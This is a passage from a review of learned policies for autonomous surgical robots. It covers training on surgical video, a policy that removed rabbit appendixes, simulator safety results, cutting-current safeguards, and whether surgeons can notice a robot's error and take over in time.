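ACT's increase from one success to ten is too large to be chance. Adding more phantom recordings did not help, so the improvement didn't come from the amount of data. GR00T-H gained only two successes, which could easily be chance. It had already trained on a large amount of surgical data, so the video probably added less. ACT improved less on chicken breast with fake blood, which looked unlike either source, going from one success to four. On the same task, GR00T-H went from four to seven and π₀ stayed at one.

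The row with zeroed movements is meant to separate the effect of seeing real tissue from the effect of the estimated motion. Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing tissue explains little of the gain. But the zeros are false labels that train the policy to keep the instrument still when real tissue is in view, which may have cancelled some of the benefit of the images. A fairer comparison would have left the movements out of the training loss.

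Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did something close to that in *Surgical WAM*. They started from a model that had learned only to predict the next images in surgical video, without any movement data, and then trained it on demonstrations with kinematics. Learning from the surgical video first raised the model's average success on four simulated tasks from 63.5% to 77.8%.

*SurgTransfer* (2026) describes another way to learn without measured motion. A network learns its own codes for what changes over several frames of unlabelled video, and another model uses the codes to generate video of similar actions in a different scene. The paper evaluates the generated video, partly through surgeons' ratings, but does not test the method on a robot. To control a robot, someone would still have to translate the codes into instrument movements.

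SurgVIL's second task was to cut a clipped tube on a gallbladder. With video added, ACT's successes on ordinary pig tissue rose from 3 to 14 out of 20, π₀'s from 0 to 7, and GR00T-H's from 4 to 11. The team took the 700 videos from ImitateCholec's laboratory recordings of pig gallbladders and set aside the measured kinematics. These videos were much cleaner than hospital video and showed the same kind of tissue as the test, so the result supports the method more than it supports using whatever footage hospitals have.

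Even the best of these policies failed in 30% of the cutting trials on ordinary pig tissue. Chen and colleagues counted a trial as a failure if it took more than 40 seconds or if a person stopped it because the robot seemed likely to damage tissue. Their totals don't separate slow trials from stopped ones, although a surgeon would care far more about the stopped ones. They report that policies trained only on phantoms sometimes approached the wrong tube, and that this happened less often after they added video.

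### What recordings leave out

**Force.** Of the 119 data sets in the pool, Nelson and colleagues mention synchronised force measurements in only one, which is for ultrasound scanning. Without force measurements, a policy can copy how far a surgeon pulled but not how hard. Tissue behaves roughly like a spring when stretched slightly, so if a patient's tissue is twice as stiff as the tissue in the demonstration, the same small movement pulls about twice as hard. A surgeon can partly judge tension from how the tissue whitens or stretches. A policy might learn the same signs, but only if the recordings include enough examples of tissue with different stiffness.

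Nelson and colleagues note that the next action in a real operation often doesn't follow from the current image. It can depend on the patient's history, what happened ten minutes earlier or the surgeon's preference. A surgeon may leave a band of tissue alone because a scan showed a vessel behind it, but the recording shows only that the instrument went elsewhere. Labels help a little. The team had people mark the phases in part of the Versius recordings and trained a program to label the rest, but the program identified the phase correctly only about 65% of the time in gallbladder operations and 75% in hysterectomies. Five data sets also record where the operator was looking, but not why.

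**Complications.** If a gallbladder operation takes about an hour, the 79 hours of patient recordings cover roughly 80 operations. A complication that affects one patient in 300 would be missing from a set of that size about three times out of four, since (299/300)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.77. If it did appear once, that example would teach a policy little about how to respond. Laboratories can stage failures, and one university contributed 299 recordings labelled as failed attempts to hold tissue aside, but neither GR00T-H nor the new simulator used them in training.

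Imitation learning treats every demonstration as correct. The documents accompanying the pooled data give the operator's skill level, so engineers could exclude beginners, but experts also make mistakes. The best evidence of good surgery is often how the patient fares weeks later, and Nelson and colleagues do not list this among the details that contributors record. If a surgical clip looks secure on video but leaks two days later, the recording would therefore enter the training data as a success.

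### Consent, ownership and selection

Nelson and colleagues cite ethics review and privacy law as reasons why surgical data are scarce, but they do not describe what the patients in the 499 hours of recordings agreed to. The patients' consent matters because the collection is public under a licence (CC BY 4.0) that lets anyone, including a company, copy and adapt it if they give credit. The licence cannot be revoked. If a patient objected later, the publishers could remove the recording from their own site but not from the computers of people who had downloaded it, and models already trained on it would not change.

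Video from inside the body seldom identifies a patient once editors have removed names and any frames filmed outside the body. In the United States, hospitals can generally share de-identified records without asking the patient. But a patient who agreed to a recording for teaching surgeons might feel differently about its use to train a commercial robot. Hospitals could ask about the two uses separately on the consent form and state whether the recording will become public.

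The hospital usually keeps the video, while the manufacturer controls access to the kinematics, so either can prevent the recordings from being used for ordinary imitation learning. The pool contains so many real operations mainly because CMR Surgical decided to share its recordings. Methods such as SurgVIL weaken the manufacturer's control, because anyone with the video can estimate the movements. The SurgiPose team want to do this with robotic surgery videos from the internet, which would require no agreement with the manufacturer. The patients and surgeons in those videos might never know that they had been used.

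Surgeons also have reasons to be selective about what they share. Software that recovers instrument movements from video can be used to grade the surgeon as well as to train a robot, so a surgeon may prefer to keep a clumsy operation private. Most robotic surgery videos on the internet were posted for teaching or demonstration, and people tend to choose ones with clear anatomy and a good result. A policy that learned from these videos would be trained on few of the difficult cases in which a patient most needs a good surgeon. Tests drawn from the same videos would not reveal this gap.

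## A learned policy operates on four live rabbits

Labels estimated from video, like SurgVIL's, can be wrong by several millimetres. A group at Seoul National University Hospital and the company Rosota avoided this problem by putting sensors on the surgeon's hand-held instruments. In September 2026, Yee and colleagues reported that a policy trained on these recordings removed the appendixes of three live rabbits, cutting the tissue with electric current. In a fourth rabbit, a safety program stopped the robot before the policy could act.

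### A sensor on the surgeon's instrument

A rigid instrument in a trocar can tilt up and down, swing left and right, roll about its own axis, and slide in and out. The Seoul group's logger, a small box on the part of the shaft outside the body, records all four movements. A motion sensor measures the angles. A light-based distance sensor points down the shaft at the trocar, and the insertion depth is

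d = ℓ − r

where ℓ is the length of the shaft from the sensor to the tip and r is the measured distance to the trocar. A magnetic sensor on the handle records how far the jaws are open, and another channel records when the surgeon presses the pedal for the cutting current.

The left-right angle is the least reliable measurement because it depends on a compass that drifts in an operating room, so the team left it out of the policy's input. They still used it to calculate the movements the policy had to copy, but only as changes within a 1.6-second action chunk, during which the drift was at most 0.06 degrees. SRT's relative movements cancelled the da Vinci's position errors in the same way.

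To check the logger, the team had a robot arm move an instrument through a trocar in a phantom and compared the logger's readings with the arm's own. The depth error was 1.36 millimetres, and the errors in roll and up-down tilt were under half a degree. Locating the same shaft from its edges in the endoscope image gave a median error of 10.7 millimetres. The arm moved the instrument freely in this test, so the figures don't show how accurate the logger is when the instrument pulls on tissue.

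### Correcting each channel's delay

Each measurement is recorded slightly after the event, and the delays differ. In the first version of the logger, the angles arrived about 25 milliseconds late, the endoscope image 42, the jaw opening 79 and the insertion depth 349. The depth was late mainly because the software smoothed it with a running average that gave each new reading a weight of only one tenth.

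The team described each channel's response to a movement of frequency ω as

H(jω) = e^(−jωL) / (1 + jωT)

Here L is a pure delay, which shifts the whole signal, and T is a lag, which delays the signal and also shrinks fast movements. For depth, lag made up 93% of the total delay. If the surgeon moved the instrument in and out once a second, the recorded movement was 42% of its true size. Moving the signal back in time corrects the delay but can't restore the lost size.

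Yee and colleagues moved each channel back by its own delay, which reduced the depth error from 2.69 to 1.36 millimetres. For the live animals, they built a wireless version with a faster distance sensor, which cut the depth delay to about 60 milliseconds.

Without this correction, depth lagged the angles by 325 milliseconds, or more than three of the policy's steps. In simulated tests, a policy trained on uncorrected recordings lifted the appendix without a safety violation in three of 16 attempts, compared with 13 of 16 after correction. Yet the uncorrected policy had a lower average error on held-out recordings, at 0.138 compared with 0.148, probably because those recordings had the same timing fault and reproducing it improved the score.

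### From 849 demonstrations to a policy

The team first recorded 533 demonstrations on two dead rabbits, with the appendix placed inside a training box, and used these recordings to choose the policy's design. They then recorded surgery on four live rabbits in a single session. After removing recordings with sensor faults, missing labels or unrelated activity, they had 849 demonstrations totaling 135 minutes, with an average length of under ten seconds.

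The team chose a diffusion policy that processes images with DINOv3, a large network that had already learned general visual features from other images. They retrained only the last block of DINOv3, which holds 7.1 million of the network's 85.7 million adjustable numbers.

The policy also receives the current phase of the operation: approach with the grasper, lift, approach with the cutting instrument, or cut. It needs this because its other inputs cover only 0.2 seconds, which is often too short to show how far the operation has progressed. The four phases do not include closing the stump, which surgeons do in a human appendectomy, usually with loops, clips or staples.

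Yee and colleagues also tested whether training on the dead rabbits first would help. This training reduced the error on held-out recordings when they used only a quarter of the live-animal data, but made almost no difference when they used all of it. They conclude that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue, and that a device that records in the operating room is therefore necessary.

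This experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. It relies on offline measures, including the error on held-out recordings that had already misled the team, and it doesn't show how a policy trained only on dead tissue would perform in a live animal. The conclusion also suits Rosota, a spin-off from the hospital whose chief executive, Yechan Seo, is one of the study's authors. Wowtale (2026) reports that the company raised about $965,000 in July and is building its business around collecting surgical data. However, the team released both sets of demonstrations, so other researchers can check the training results.

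### Four operations in one day

The team tested the policy on four other rabbits, using two general-purpose robot arms that held ordinary laparoscopic instruments. In each animal, the surgeon placed the instruments, compared their starting positions with those in the demonstrations, and handed control to the policy.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix removed under policy control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
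| Time under policy control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time with cutting current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Largest trocar error | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | Not applicable |
| Alive after seven days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In each completed operation, the robot went from the grasper's approach to the cut in a single rollout, during which the surgeon did not touch the instruments. The robot moved at half the recorded speed, because the surgeons' instruments had reached 110 millimetres per second and the controller allowed only 50. The three steps it carried out between predictions therefore took 0.6 seconds, rather than 0.3 at the recorded speed.

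In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over the left arm in a position where its joints had little room to move. The governor, a fixed safety program separate from the policy, stopped the arm because it was too close to a joint limit. The surgeon then finished the operation by hand.

The check before handover was unlikely to catch this problem. A robot arm can hold an instrument in the same position with its joints bent in different ways, and recordings of hand-held surgery contain no robot joint positions to compare. The check also wasn't strictly enforced. In rabbits 2 and 3, the surgeon handed over control even though only four of the six measured quantities were within the range of the demonstrations, and the policy succeeded.

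Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to the controller, so the policy succeeded in all three rollouts it began. But a hospital would be buying the whole system, which succeeded in three of four animals. With so few animals, the system's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 95%. The seven-day follow-up could have revealed a leak or a burn that was invisible during the operation, but the team found no gross abnormality in any animal.

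### What the surgeon controlled

During each rollout, the surgeon pressed a key to tell the policy which phase the operation was in. The team had built a program to identify the phase from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of the steps under policy control, about as often as a random choice among the four phases would. In earlier tests on a dead rabbit, it had jumped to the final phase after a median of 10.6 seconds. The program could not undo a premature jump because the team had designed it to move only forward, since the phases always occur in the same order.

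A wrong phase can be dangerous. In the simulator, the policy completed its approach safely in 13 of 16 attempts when it received the correct phase, but in only four when it relied on the video-based program. Its safety violations rose from three to eight. The system therefore depended on the surgeon's keypresses. Yee and colleagues say they do not claim full autonomy. Level 2 is the closest fit on Yang and colleagues' scale.

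The surgeon controlled when the robot moved on to cutting by pressing a key, but the policy determined exactly where the instrument closed. To prevent a cut in the wrong place, the surgeon had to see the error on the screen and take over. The surgeon could do this at any moment but had little time, since the operation took 15 seconds.

The cutting current had separate protection. It could switch on only if the policy's request passed five gates:

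1. the request was above a set threshold;
2. the policy made two requests in a row;
3. the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed;
4. the system was armed;
5. the operator's interlock allowed it.

The first two gates block weak or momentary requests, and the last two let people keep the current off regardless of what the policy does. The team found the jaws closed in all 108 samples recorded while the current was on. This shows that the third gate worked, but it is weak evidence about the policy, since the gate would have blocked the current if the jaws had been open. None of the five gates checks what tissue is between the jaws.

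The governor also monitored the trocar error, which is the distance between the instrument's shaft and the point where it should pass through the abdominal wall. A large error means the instrument is pulling on the wall. Under policy control, the error never exceeded 0.84 millimetres, below the 5-millimetre limit at which the robot stops. All of that day's breaches of the limit occurred while a person was teleoperating the robot.

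The result shows that handing control back to a person doesn't remove every hazard, so the governor should stay active during teleoperation too. It doesn't show that the policy was safer than a surgeon, because the policy controlled the instruments for only 66 seconds in total, after a person had put them in a good starting position. A fair comparison would measure breaches per minute while the surgeon and the policy performed the same movements.

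### Lower error, more safety violations

Before the live operations, Yee and colleagues compared 31 policy designs in a physics simulator. They reconstructed six soft organs from depth-camera recordings of a dead rabbit and gave each design 16 attempts of 15 seconds each. An attempt counted as a safety violation if the trocar error exceeded 10 millimetres, which happened when the policy pushed an instrument hard into tissue or drove it into the floor of the training box.

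One comparison varied how much of the image network the team retrained on the surgical recordings.

| Blocks retrained | Average error on held-out recordings | Attempts with a safety violation | Full approaches without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 1 of 16 (6%) | 7 of 16 |
| Last 1 | 0.148 | 3 of 16 (19%) | 13 of 16 |
| Last 2 | 0.146 | 3 of 16 (19%) | 8 of 16 |
| Last 3 | 0.143 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 6 of 16 |
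| Last 4 | 0.142 | 11 of 16 (69%) | 5 of 16 |

The error fell with every additional block, while the violations rose from 1 to 11. An engineer who looked only at the error would have chosen the design with the most violations in this comparison. ResNet-18, an older image network, had 14 violations in 16 attempts, even though its error of 0.145 was also lower than the unmodified DINOv3's.

Sixteen attempts per design are enough to distinguish the extremes but not similar designs. The plausible range for the true violation rate is 1% to 28% with no retrained blocks and 44% to 86% with four, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. But if one design has a single violation, another needs at least seven for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The chosen design's lead over the unmodified network, 13 full approaches to seven,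 falls just short of significance. Its success rate is also probably an overestimate, because the best result among 31 designs is usually due partly to luck.

The simulator was a poor guide to the absolute rate of violations. The chosen design had three violations in 16 short simulated attempts, but none in about 18 minutes on the real robot with a dead rabbit. The 69% figure for the worst design is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often it would injure animals.

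The simulator may also account for part of the mismatch. Retraining more blocks fits the network more closely to the look of the recordings, which helps on held-out recordings that look similar but may hurt on a simulator's artificial images. The team ran only the winning design on the real robot, so nobody knows how often the others would have caused violations there. But a policy in a hospital would also receive images unlike its training data, and testing it on recordings that resemble that data can't show how it would respond.

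Error on held-out recordings also doesn't measure the effect of how the robot uses a policy's predictions. When the robot carried out only one step of each chunk instead of three, the chosen policy's violations rose from three in 16 to 11 in 16, although the trained policy and its error on the recordings were unchanged. The policy was predicting from new images more often, which helps only if it responds to them well, and here it became less safe. This fits Zhang and colleagues' argument for action chunks.

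### The same mismatch in other robots

Researchers had already found that a policy with low error on recordings can still fail at the task. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, trained simulated robots on everyday tasks and saved many versions of each policy. The version with the lowest error on held-out data did 10% to 100% worse than the best one.

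Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, ran 930 rollouts on a cheap robot arm that had to pick up a ball. The kind of policy with the lowest error on held-out recordings succeeded in only three of 110 rollouts, and in nearly all the others the arm never moved. The demonstrations began with a short pause before the operator moved, so the policy had learned to stay still at the start, which lowered its error on the held-out recordings. When Cowling trained on recordings without the pause, matched policies succeeded in 34 of 70 rollouts, up from two of 40, although their error was slightly higher. The comparison between kinds of policy is somewhat unfair because Cowling measured their errors over different lengths of movement.

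His results also suggest caution in drawing conclusions from 16 attempts with one trained policy. He trained one type of policy four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random starting values. The four copies had almost the same error, but the arm started moving in two of ten rollouts with one copy and in three, six and ten of ten with the others. A test of a single copy may therefore be weak evidence about the design.

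Held-out recordings may still be useful if engineers score the moments when accuracy matters most. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had an AI model pick out these moments in each demonstration, such as a grasp, and measured the error only there. They also adjusted for small differences in timing. Across 27 policies in simulation, the rank correlation between error and success improved from −0.61 to −0.87. A correlation of −1 would mean that a lower error always went with a higher success rate. On tasks missing from the training data, the correlation was weaker, at −0.69.

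Huang and colleagues don't propose to replace tests on real robots. Their method could also miss an important kind of error in surgery. An instrument can press on the abdominal wall or a nearby organ during an ordinary approach, and the AI model wouldn't mark that approach as critical.

### The acceptance gates

Because the average error had proved unreliable, Yee and colleagues changed how they checked the policy for live animals. They kept the last 5% of the recordings out of training and, before the check, set requirements, or gates, that the policy had to meet on those recordings.

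The policy had to predict every closing of the jaws to within one step. Its rate of false requests for cutting current had to be at most 0.05 and was 0.019. Its rate of missed requests had to be at most 0.30 and was 0.032. The stricter limit on false requests makes sense because a surgeon can repeat a missed cut but can't undo a burn. The last gate was for gain, the size of a response relative to its input, which had to be at least 0.8 for each arm and was 0.86 and 0.82.

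The team set the limits beforehand, so it couldn't relax them after seeing the results, which matters most for a close result like 0.82. The gates also measured specific events, such as switching on the current, instead of averaging over every small movement. But the test recordings came from the same four rabbits as the training data, so they didn't show how the policy would handle a new animal. They also included only instrument positions that a surgeon had chosen, so they didn't test the policy from positions its errors might lead to.

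The simulator and the tests on a dead rabbit let a policy make its own errors, but the team had run them on an earlier policy with the same design and different training data. Those tests provided evidence for the design. The evidence for the final policy before it operated on a live animal came mainly from recordings.

### Other policies in live animals

Long, Lin and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), had already tested learned policies in a live animal, but they trained the policies in a simulator instead of on surgeons' recordings. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. CUHK (2025) reports that the robot pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in the animal.

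CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* explains how the policies could move from the simulator to the real robot without further training. One part of the system analyses the endoscope image, and another converts the result into physical quantities. The learned policy uses these to choose a movement, so it doesn't have to work directly from the image, which looks different in a simulator. A conventional controller carries out the movement while using the image to correct the instrument's position.

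This has two advantages for safety. A policy in a simulator can make thousands of mistakes without hurting an animal, so it can learn from the situations its own errors create. Engineers can also check the physical quantities separately, for example by comparing the estimated distance to a vessel with a measured one. But they have to build a realistic enough simulator and define a score for success, which is easier for picking up gauze than for deciding where to cut.

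CUHK's *The Surgeon's Third Hand* (2025) presents the robot as an assistant that takes over routine tasks while the surgeon makes the more complex decisions. The three tasks fit that role. A surgeon can usually release tissue or drop gauze without harm, though a clip on the wrong vessel is harder to undo. The rabbit policy also cut tissue with electric current, which Yee and colleagues believe no learned policy had done in a live animal before. The university describes the Hong Kong robot's performance as consistent but doesn't report how many attempts it made or how many failed, so its reliability can't be compared with the Seoul system's.

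A group in Dresden trained a policy to do another of a surgical assistant's jobs, holding the bowel taut while a surgeon works on it (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*). The surgeon points an instrument at a piece of bowel, and the robot grasps it. Once the surgeon has grasped the other end, the robot pulls. The surgeon's own instrument movements trigger the next phase, without a keypress.

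The policy has a separate output layer for each phase, and learned to recognise the phases from labelled demonstrations. It succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on a phantom, compared with 10 of 20 for the same transformer design without these layers. It also succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts on bowel from dead pigs, which was absent from its training data. Mazza and colleagues have also tried the policy in live pigs, but so far they have reported examples without a success rate. Some of the live attempts failed at the grasp, which they attribute to the policy's poor depth perception.

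## Whether a surgeon can notice an error and take over in time

In the rabbit operations, the surgeon could take back control from the policy at any moment. This protects the animal only if the surgeon can act before an error does harm. No published study appears to have measured how quickly surgeons take over from an autonomous robot operating on soft tissue, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of car drivers and of people supervising other robots, and from a few small surgical experiments.

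Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. The robot steered the camera in about 70% of them, and all the tests took place in simulators, on phantoms or on tissue outside the body. Most measured workload, speed or accuracy, not how a surgeon recovers when the robot makes a mistake. Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, looked for studies of how full or partial autonomy affects patients' outcomes and found none.

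### The steps of a takeover

To take over, a surgeon has to notice that something looks wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and regain the controls. Any damage then needs repair. The first four steps must fit into the window W between the first visible sign of the error and the harm:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(regain) < W

If they take longer than W, only repair is possible, which may mean picking up a dropped needle or doing a second operation to rebuild a bile duct.

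A stop button shortens the surgeon's response time, because the surgeon can press it before understanding the problem. But the robot may stop with tissue stretched between its grippers, and someone still has to work out how to release the tissue.

Takeover times in driving research usually leave out the time it takes to notice a problem. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of the field, defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to take over until manual driving starts. A surgeon watching a learned policy usually gets no such alert and has to notice the error before taking over.

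### Sharing control, approving steps and watching

How large W is depends on how the surgeon supervises. Under continuous shared control, surgeon and robot move the instrument together. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human–Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement*, built such a system for drilling into the spine, in which the robot helps only while the surgeon is looking. A headset tracks the surgeon's eyes. Software calculates α, the share of the last two seconds that the surgeon spent looking steadily at the drill, the bone or the planned path, and uses it to set the robot's share of the control, w:

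w = 0 if α < 0.1; w = (α − 0.1)/0.8 if α is between 0.1 and 0.9; w = 1 if α > 0.9

Three participants each drilled three holes, 30 millimetres deep, in synthetic bone. The robot had full control of one hole, the participant had full control of another, and they shared control of the third. Partway through each hole, the participants did mental arithmetic for 20 seconds. The drill advanced at one millimetre per second, so under full robot control it could go 20 millimetres deeper with nobody watching. Under shared control, w reaches zero about 1.8 seconds after the surgeon looks away, or slightly later because the software smooths α, so the drill should advance only a couple of millimetres.

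Chen and colleagues report that shared control was the safest and least tiring of the three settings. Its advantage over full robot control follows from the design, but its safety advantage over manual drilling is harder to explain, because the system behaves like manual control once w is zero. With only three participants, that difference may be due to chance. The method also tracks only where the surgeon's eyes point, and a surgeon can look at the drill without thinking about it. It suits slow tools, because at the rabbit robot's top speed of 50 millimetres per second, an instrument could travel 90 millimetres in those 1.8 seconds.

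If the robot instead waits for approval before each step, W is as long as the surgeon wants, because nothing moves until they approve. Bone-milling robots work this way before they start to cut. *AR-Supported Supervision of Conditional Autonomous Robots* (Schreiter, Schott and colleagues, 2022) identifies what information a surgeon and a future screw-placing robot would need to exchange, and presents an augmented-reality prototype built around a robot arm with a mock drill. But approval covers only what the surgeon can foresee at the pause, and people who are asked too often learn to approve without looking.

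Of the ways to oversee a robot, people are worst at watching it with a stop control in reach, although this appears to demand the least of them. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A better robot makes watching harder, because a surgeon who sees one dangerous error in 300 operations has little reason to expect one in any given operation. Patients interviewed for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* raised the possibility that surgeons would rely on the robot too much.

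### How long drivers take

The best-known takeover times come from a driving simulator at the University of Southampton. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take over from an automated car at a simulated 70 miles per hour, with and without a distracting task. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The researchers advised designing for that whole range rather than the average, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

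Nothing dangerous was happening in these tests, so the slowest drivers may have taken their time. They might take over in less than 25.7 seconds if they felt they had to hurry.

In *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Nagy, Drexler and colleagues tested emergency takeovers using a da Vinci console as a driving simulator. Seven people typed text messages while the simulated car drove itself. When an alarm sounded, they had to put their heads into the console's display and take control. The alarm came three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian, who stepped into the road in half of the eight scenarios and stayed on the pavement in the others. Participants' average reaction times ranged from about 1.6 to 3.2 seconds, so the slowest typically reacted at about the moment the car reached the pedestrian. How well participants thought they had done was unrelated to how fast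 they reacted.

A surgeon who is already watching the endoscope picture should react faster than someone typing a message, but reacting is only the first part of taking over. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports times for both parts of 540 simulated driving takeovers. Drivers took an average of 3.1 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.9 seconds to bring the car under control, though the second part took as long as 21 seconds.

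Some fast takeovers also happen before the person has looked at the situation. In *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, a simulator study with brain imaging, 18% to 26% of drivers took control before looking back at the road. When the car first asked them to start watching the road, fewer than 2.6% took control without looking, and drivers also took over sooner. A surgical robot could similarly alert the surgeon some seconds before a difficult step.

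Driving researchers mostly debate whether drivers need five, six, seven or eight seconds of warning to take over, and *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers’ Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* settled on seven. In surgery, a robot can seriously injure a patient in that time.

### Fifty millimetres in a second

Yee and colleagues capped the speed of the rabbit robot's instruments at 50 millimetres per second. An instrument at that speed travels

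distance = speed × delay = 50 mm/s × 1 s = 50 mm

during one second of delay, which is about eight times the width of a human bile duct. At the fastest driver's 1.9 seconds, the distance is 95 millimetres.

The arm adds its own delay. It began to respond to a command after 85 milliseconds, then followed with a time constant of 205 milliseconds. At its full speed of 50 millimetres per second, it trails its target by 50 × (0.085 + 0.205), or 14.5 millimetres. If a "stop" command only cut off new targets, the instrument would still travel those 14.5 millimetres. Brakes on the motors would stop it sooner.

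This is the worst case, since instruments rarely move at the speed cap and usually slow down near tissue. At 5 millimetres per second, an instrument travels 5 millimetres during a one-second delay. A surgeon with a finger on the key can also respond to an obvious error in well under a second. But a cut a few millimetres from the right place looks much like a good one until it is finished.

The shortest of the three operations lasted 14.7 seconds under policy control, with the cutting current on for 3.2 seconds. A surgeon who took 3.1 seconds to react to the current, the average driver's time, would have reacted just as the cut ended. A surgeon as slow as the slowest Southampton driver would have reacted more than 22 seconds after it ended.

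Engineers can also work backwards from an acceptable overshoot to a speed limit. If a surgeon needs two seconds to stop the robot and an overshoot of 5 millimetres is acceptable, the robot should move no faster than 2.5 millimetres per second. At that speed, a 50-millimetre approach would take 20 seconds. Moving that slowly is tolerable near a vessel but wastes time elsewhere, so it makes sense to vary the speed limit with the distance to delicate tissue, provided the system can measure that distance.

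### Which errors a surgeon can catch

The table sorts errors from the earlier experiments, and others like them, by whether a watching surgeon could stop them.

| Error | Could a watching surgeon stop it? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The robot skips a step | Usually, if the next instruction appears on screen before it moves | Surgeon |
| An open instrument drifts slowly towards the wrong tube | Often | Surgeon, with a low speed limit |
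| The shaft pulls on the abdominal wall, out of the camera's view | Rarely | Governor |
| An arm jerks, or nears the limit of a joint | Too late | Governor |
| The current comes on while the jaws are open | Too late | Governor |
| The jaws close smoothly on the wrong structure | Only before they close | Pause for approval |

A governor works for errors that show up in something the robot already measures. The joint positions of the rabbit robot's arms are measured a thousand times a second, and the instrument moves at most 0.05 millimetres between measurements. A governor can therefore catch such an error sooner than any surgeon could, but it cannot distinguish a bile duct from an artery.

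The error in the last row is the hardest to catch, because a surgeon has to judge whether this is the right structure and the cut is too quick to allow that. The practical solution is to make the robot wait with its jaws open before cutting. The surgeon can then study the structure for as long as necessary, rather than having a fraction of a second to catch the error. Four phases in an appendix operation would need only one such pause.

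### Experience, and where the surgeon's hands are

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) examined how experience changes the decision to step in, which bears on whether a senior surgeon would be the best supervisor. Twenty-seven people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. In each tunnel, the robot eventually got stuck or took a bad turn. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by marking a place for the robot to go.

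The 11 novices stepped in earliest, often before the robot had actually failed. The five experienced operators and the 11 with intermediate experience waited longer to see whether it would recover. Compared with leaving the robot alone, novices' interventions did not significantly increase how much of the tunnel was explored, but the other groups' interventions did. In one tunnel, the robot did better without human help. Novices nonetheless rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, similar to the experts' 6.8 and well above the middle group's 4.2. Only 19 people gave a rating, and the main statistical tests treat the 108 interventions as if each came from a different person, so the differences are less certain than the published significance levels suggest.

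Waiting to see whether a robot will correct itself works well in a tunnel, where a stuck robot loses only time, but during surgery the robot may damage a blood vessel while the surgeon waits. The experts in this study also knew robots well, and this simulator best of all. A surgeon with 25 years of operating experience may still be a novice at predicting what a robot's policy will do next.

A small comparison from surgery found a similar pattern in the number of interventions. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot steered the camera during in vivo operations by two urologists. The one with 27 years of experience finished in 16.2 minutes and never had to correct the view, while the one with five years took 35.4 minutes and corrected it four times. Each surgeon did only one operation, so the difference may reflect their style as much as their skill.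 The robot had also learned from standard ways of operating that the senior surgeon happened to follow.

A surgeon who is operating alongside the robot has less freedom to intervene. Wang and colleagues tested their suture-following policies on a stationary thread, then had the best one assist a surgeon who was suturing a phantom. It followed the thread correctly for 23 of 25 stitches (92%), but only three of the five rounds of five stitches had no failures. The surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as surgeons do for human assistants, and this probably rescued some poor attempts. In both failures, the gripper was so far off that the surgeon had to put down the needle holder or the forceps to correct it. On a phantom, this takes a few seconds. If the forceps were holding a bleeding vessel, the surgeon would have to choose between controlling the bleeding and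 correcting the robot.

*SimRetract* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also from Harvard, tested a handover in the other direction, from surgeon to robot. The robot took hold of a retractor (a tool that holds a wound open) in 45 of 50 attempts on a phantom, in a median of 10.1 seconds, but in six of those 45 the tissue shifted when the surgeon let go. The handover therefore failed to keep the wound open in 22% of attempts, even though the surgeon held on until the robot had a grip, which an emergency takeover would not allow.

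### Robots that ask for help

Most participants in Jiang and colleagues' study, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help when it needed it. To do that, the robot needs some sign that something is going wrong.

One candidate is disagreement between its own predictions. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*, used a vision-language-action model that builds each action chunk from random noise, much as a diffusion policy does. They generate two chunks from the same image, A and B, starting from slightly different noise, and measure how far apart they are at each step i:

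δᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − Bᵢ‖

If δᵢ passes a fixed limit or jumps sharply from one step to the next, the robot discards the rest of the chunk, takes a new image and predicts again. It therefore carries out fewer steps per chunk when the model's predictions are uncertain than when they are steady. The robot carried out an average of 17 of a possible 25 steps while cutting, and nearly 24 while lifting tissue.

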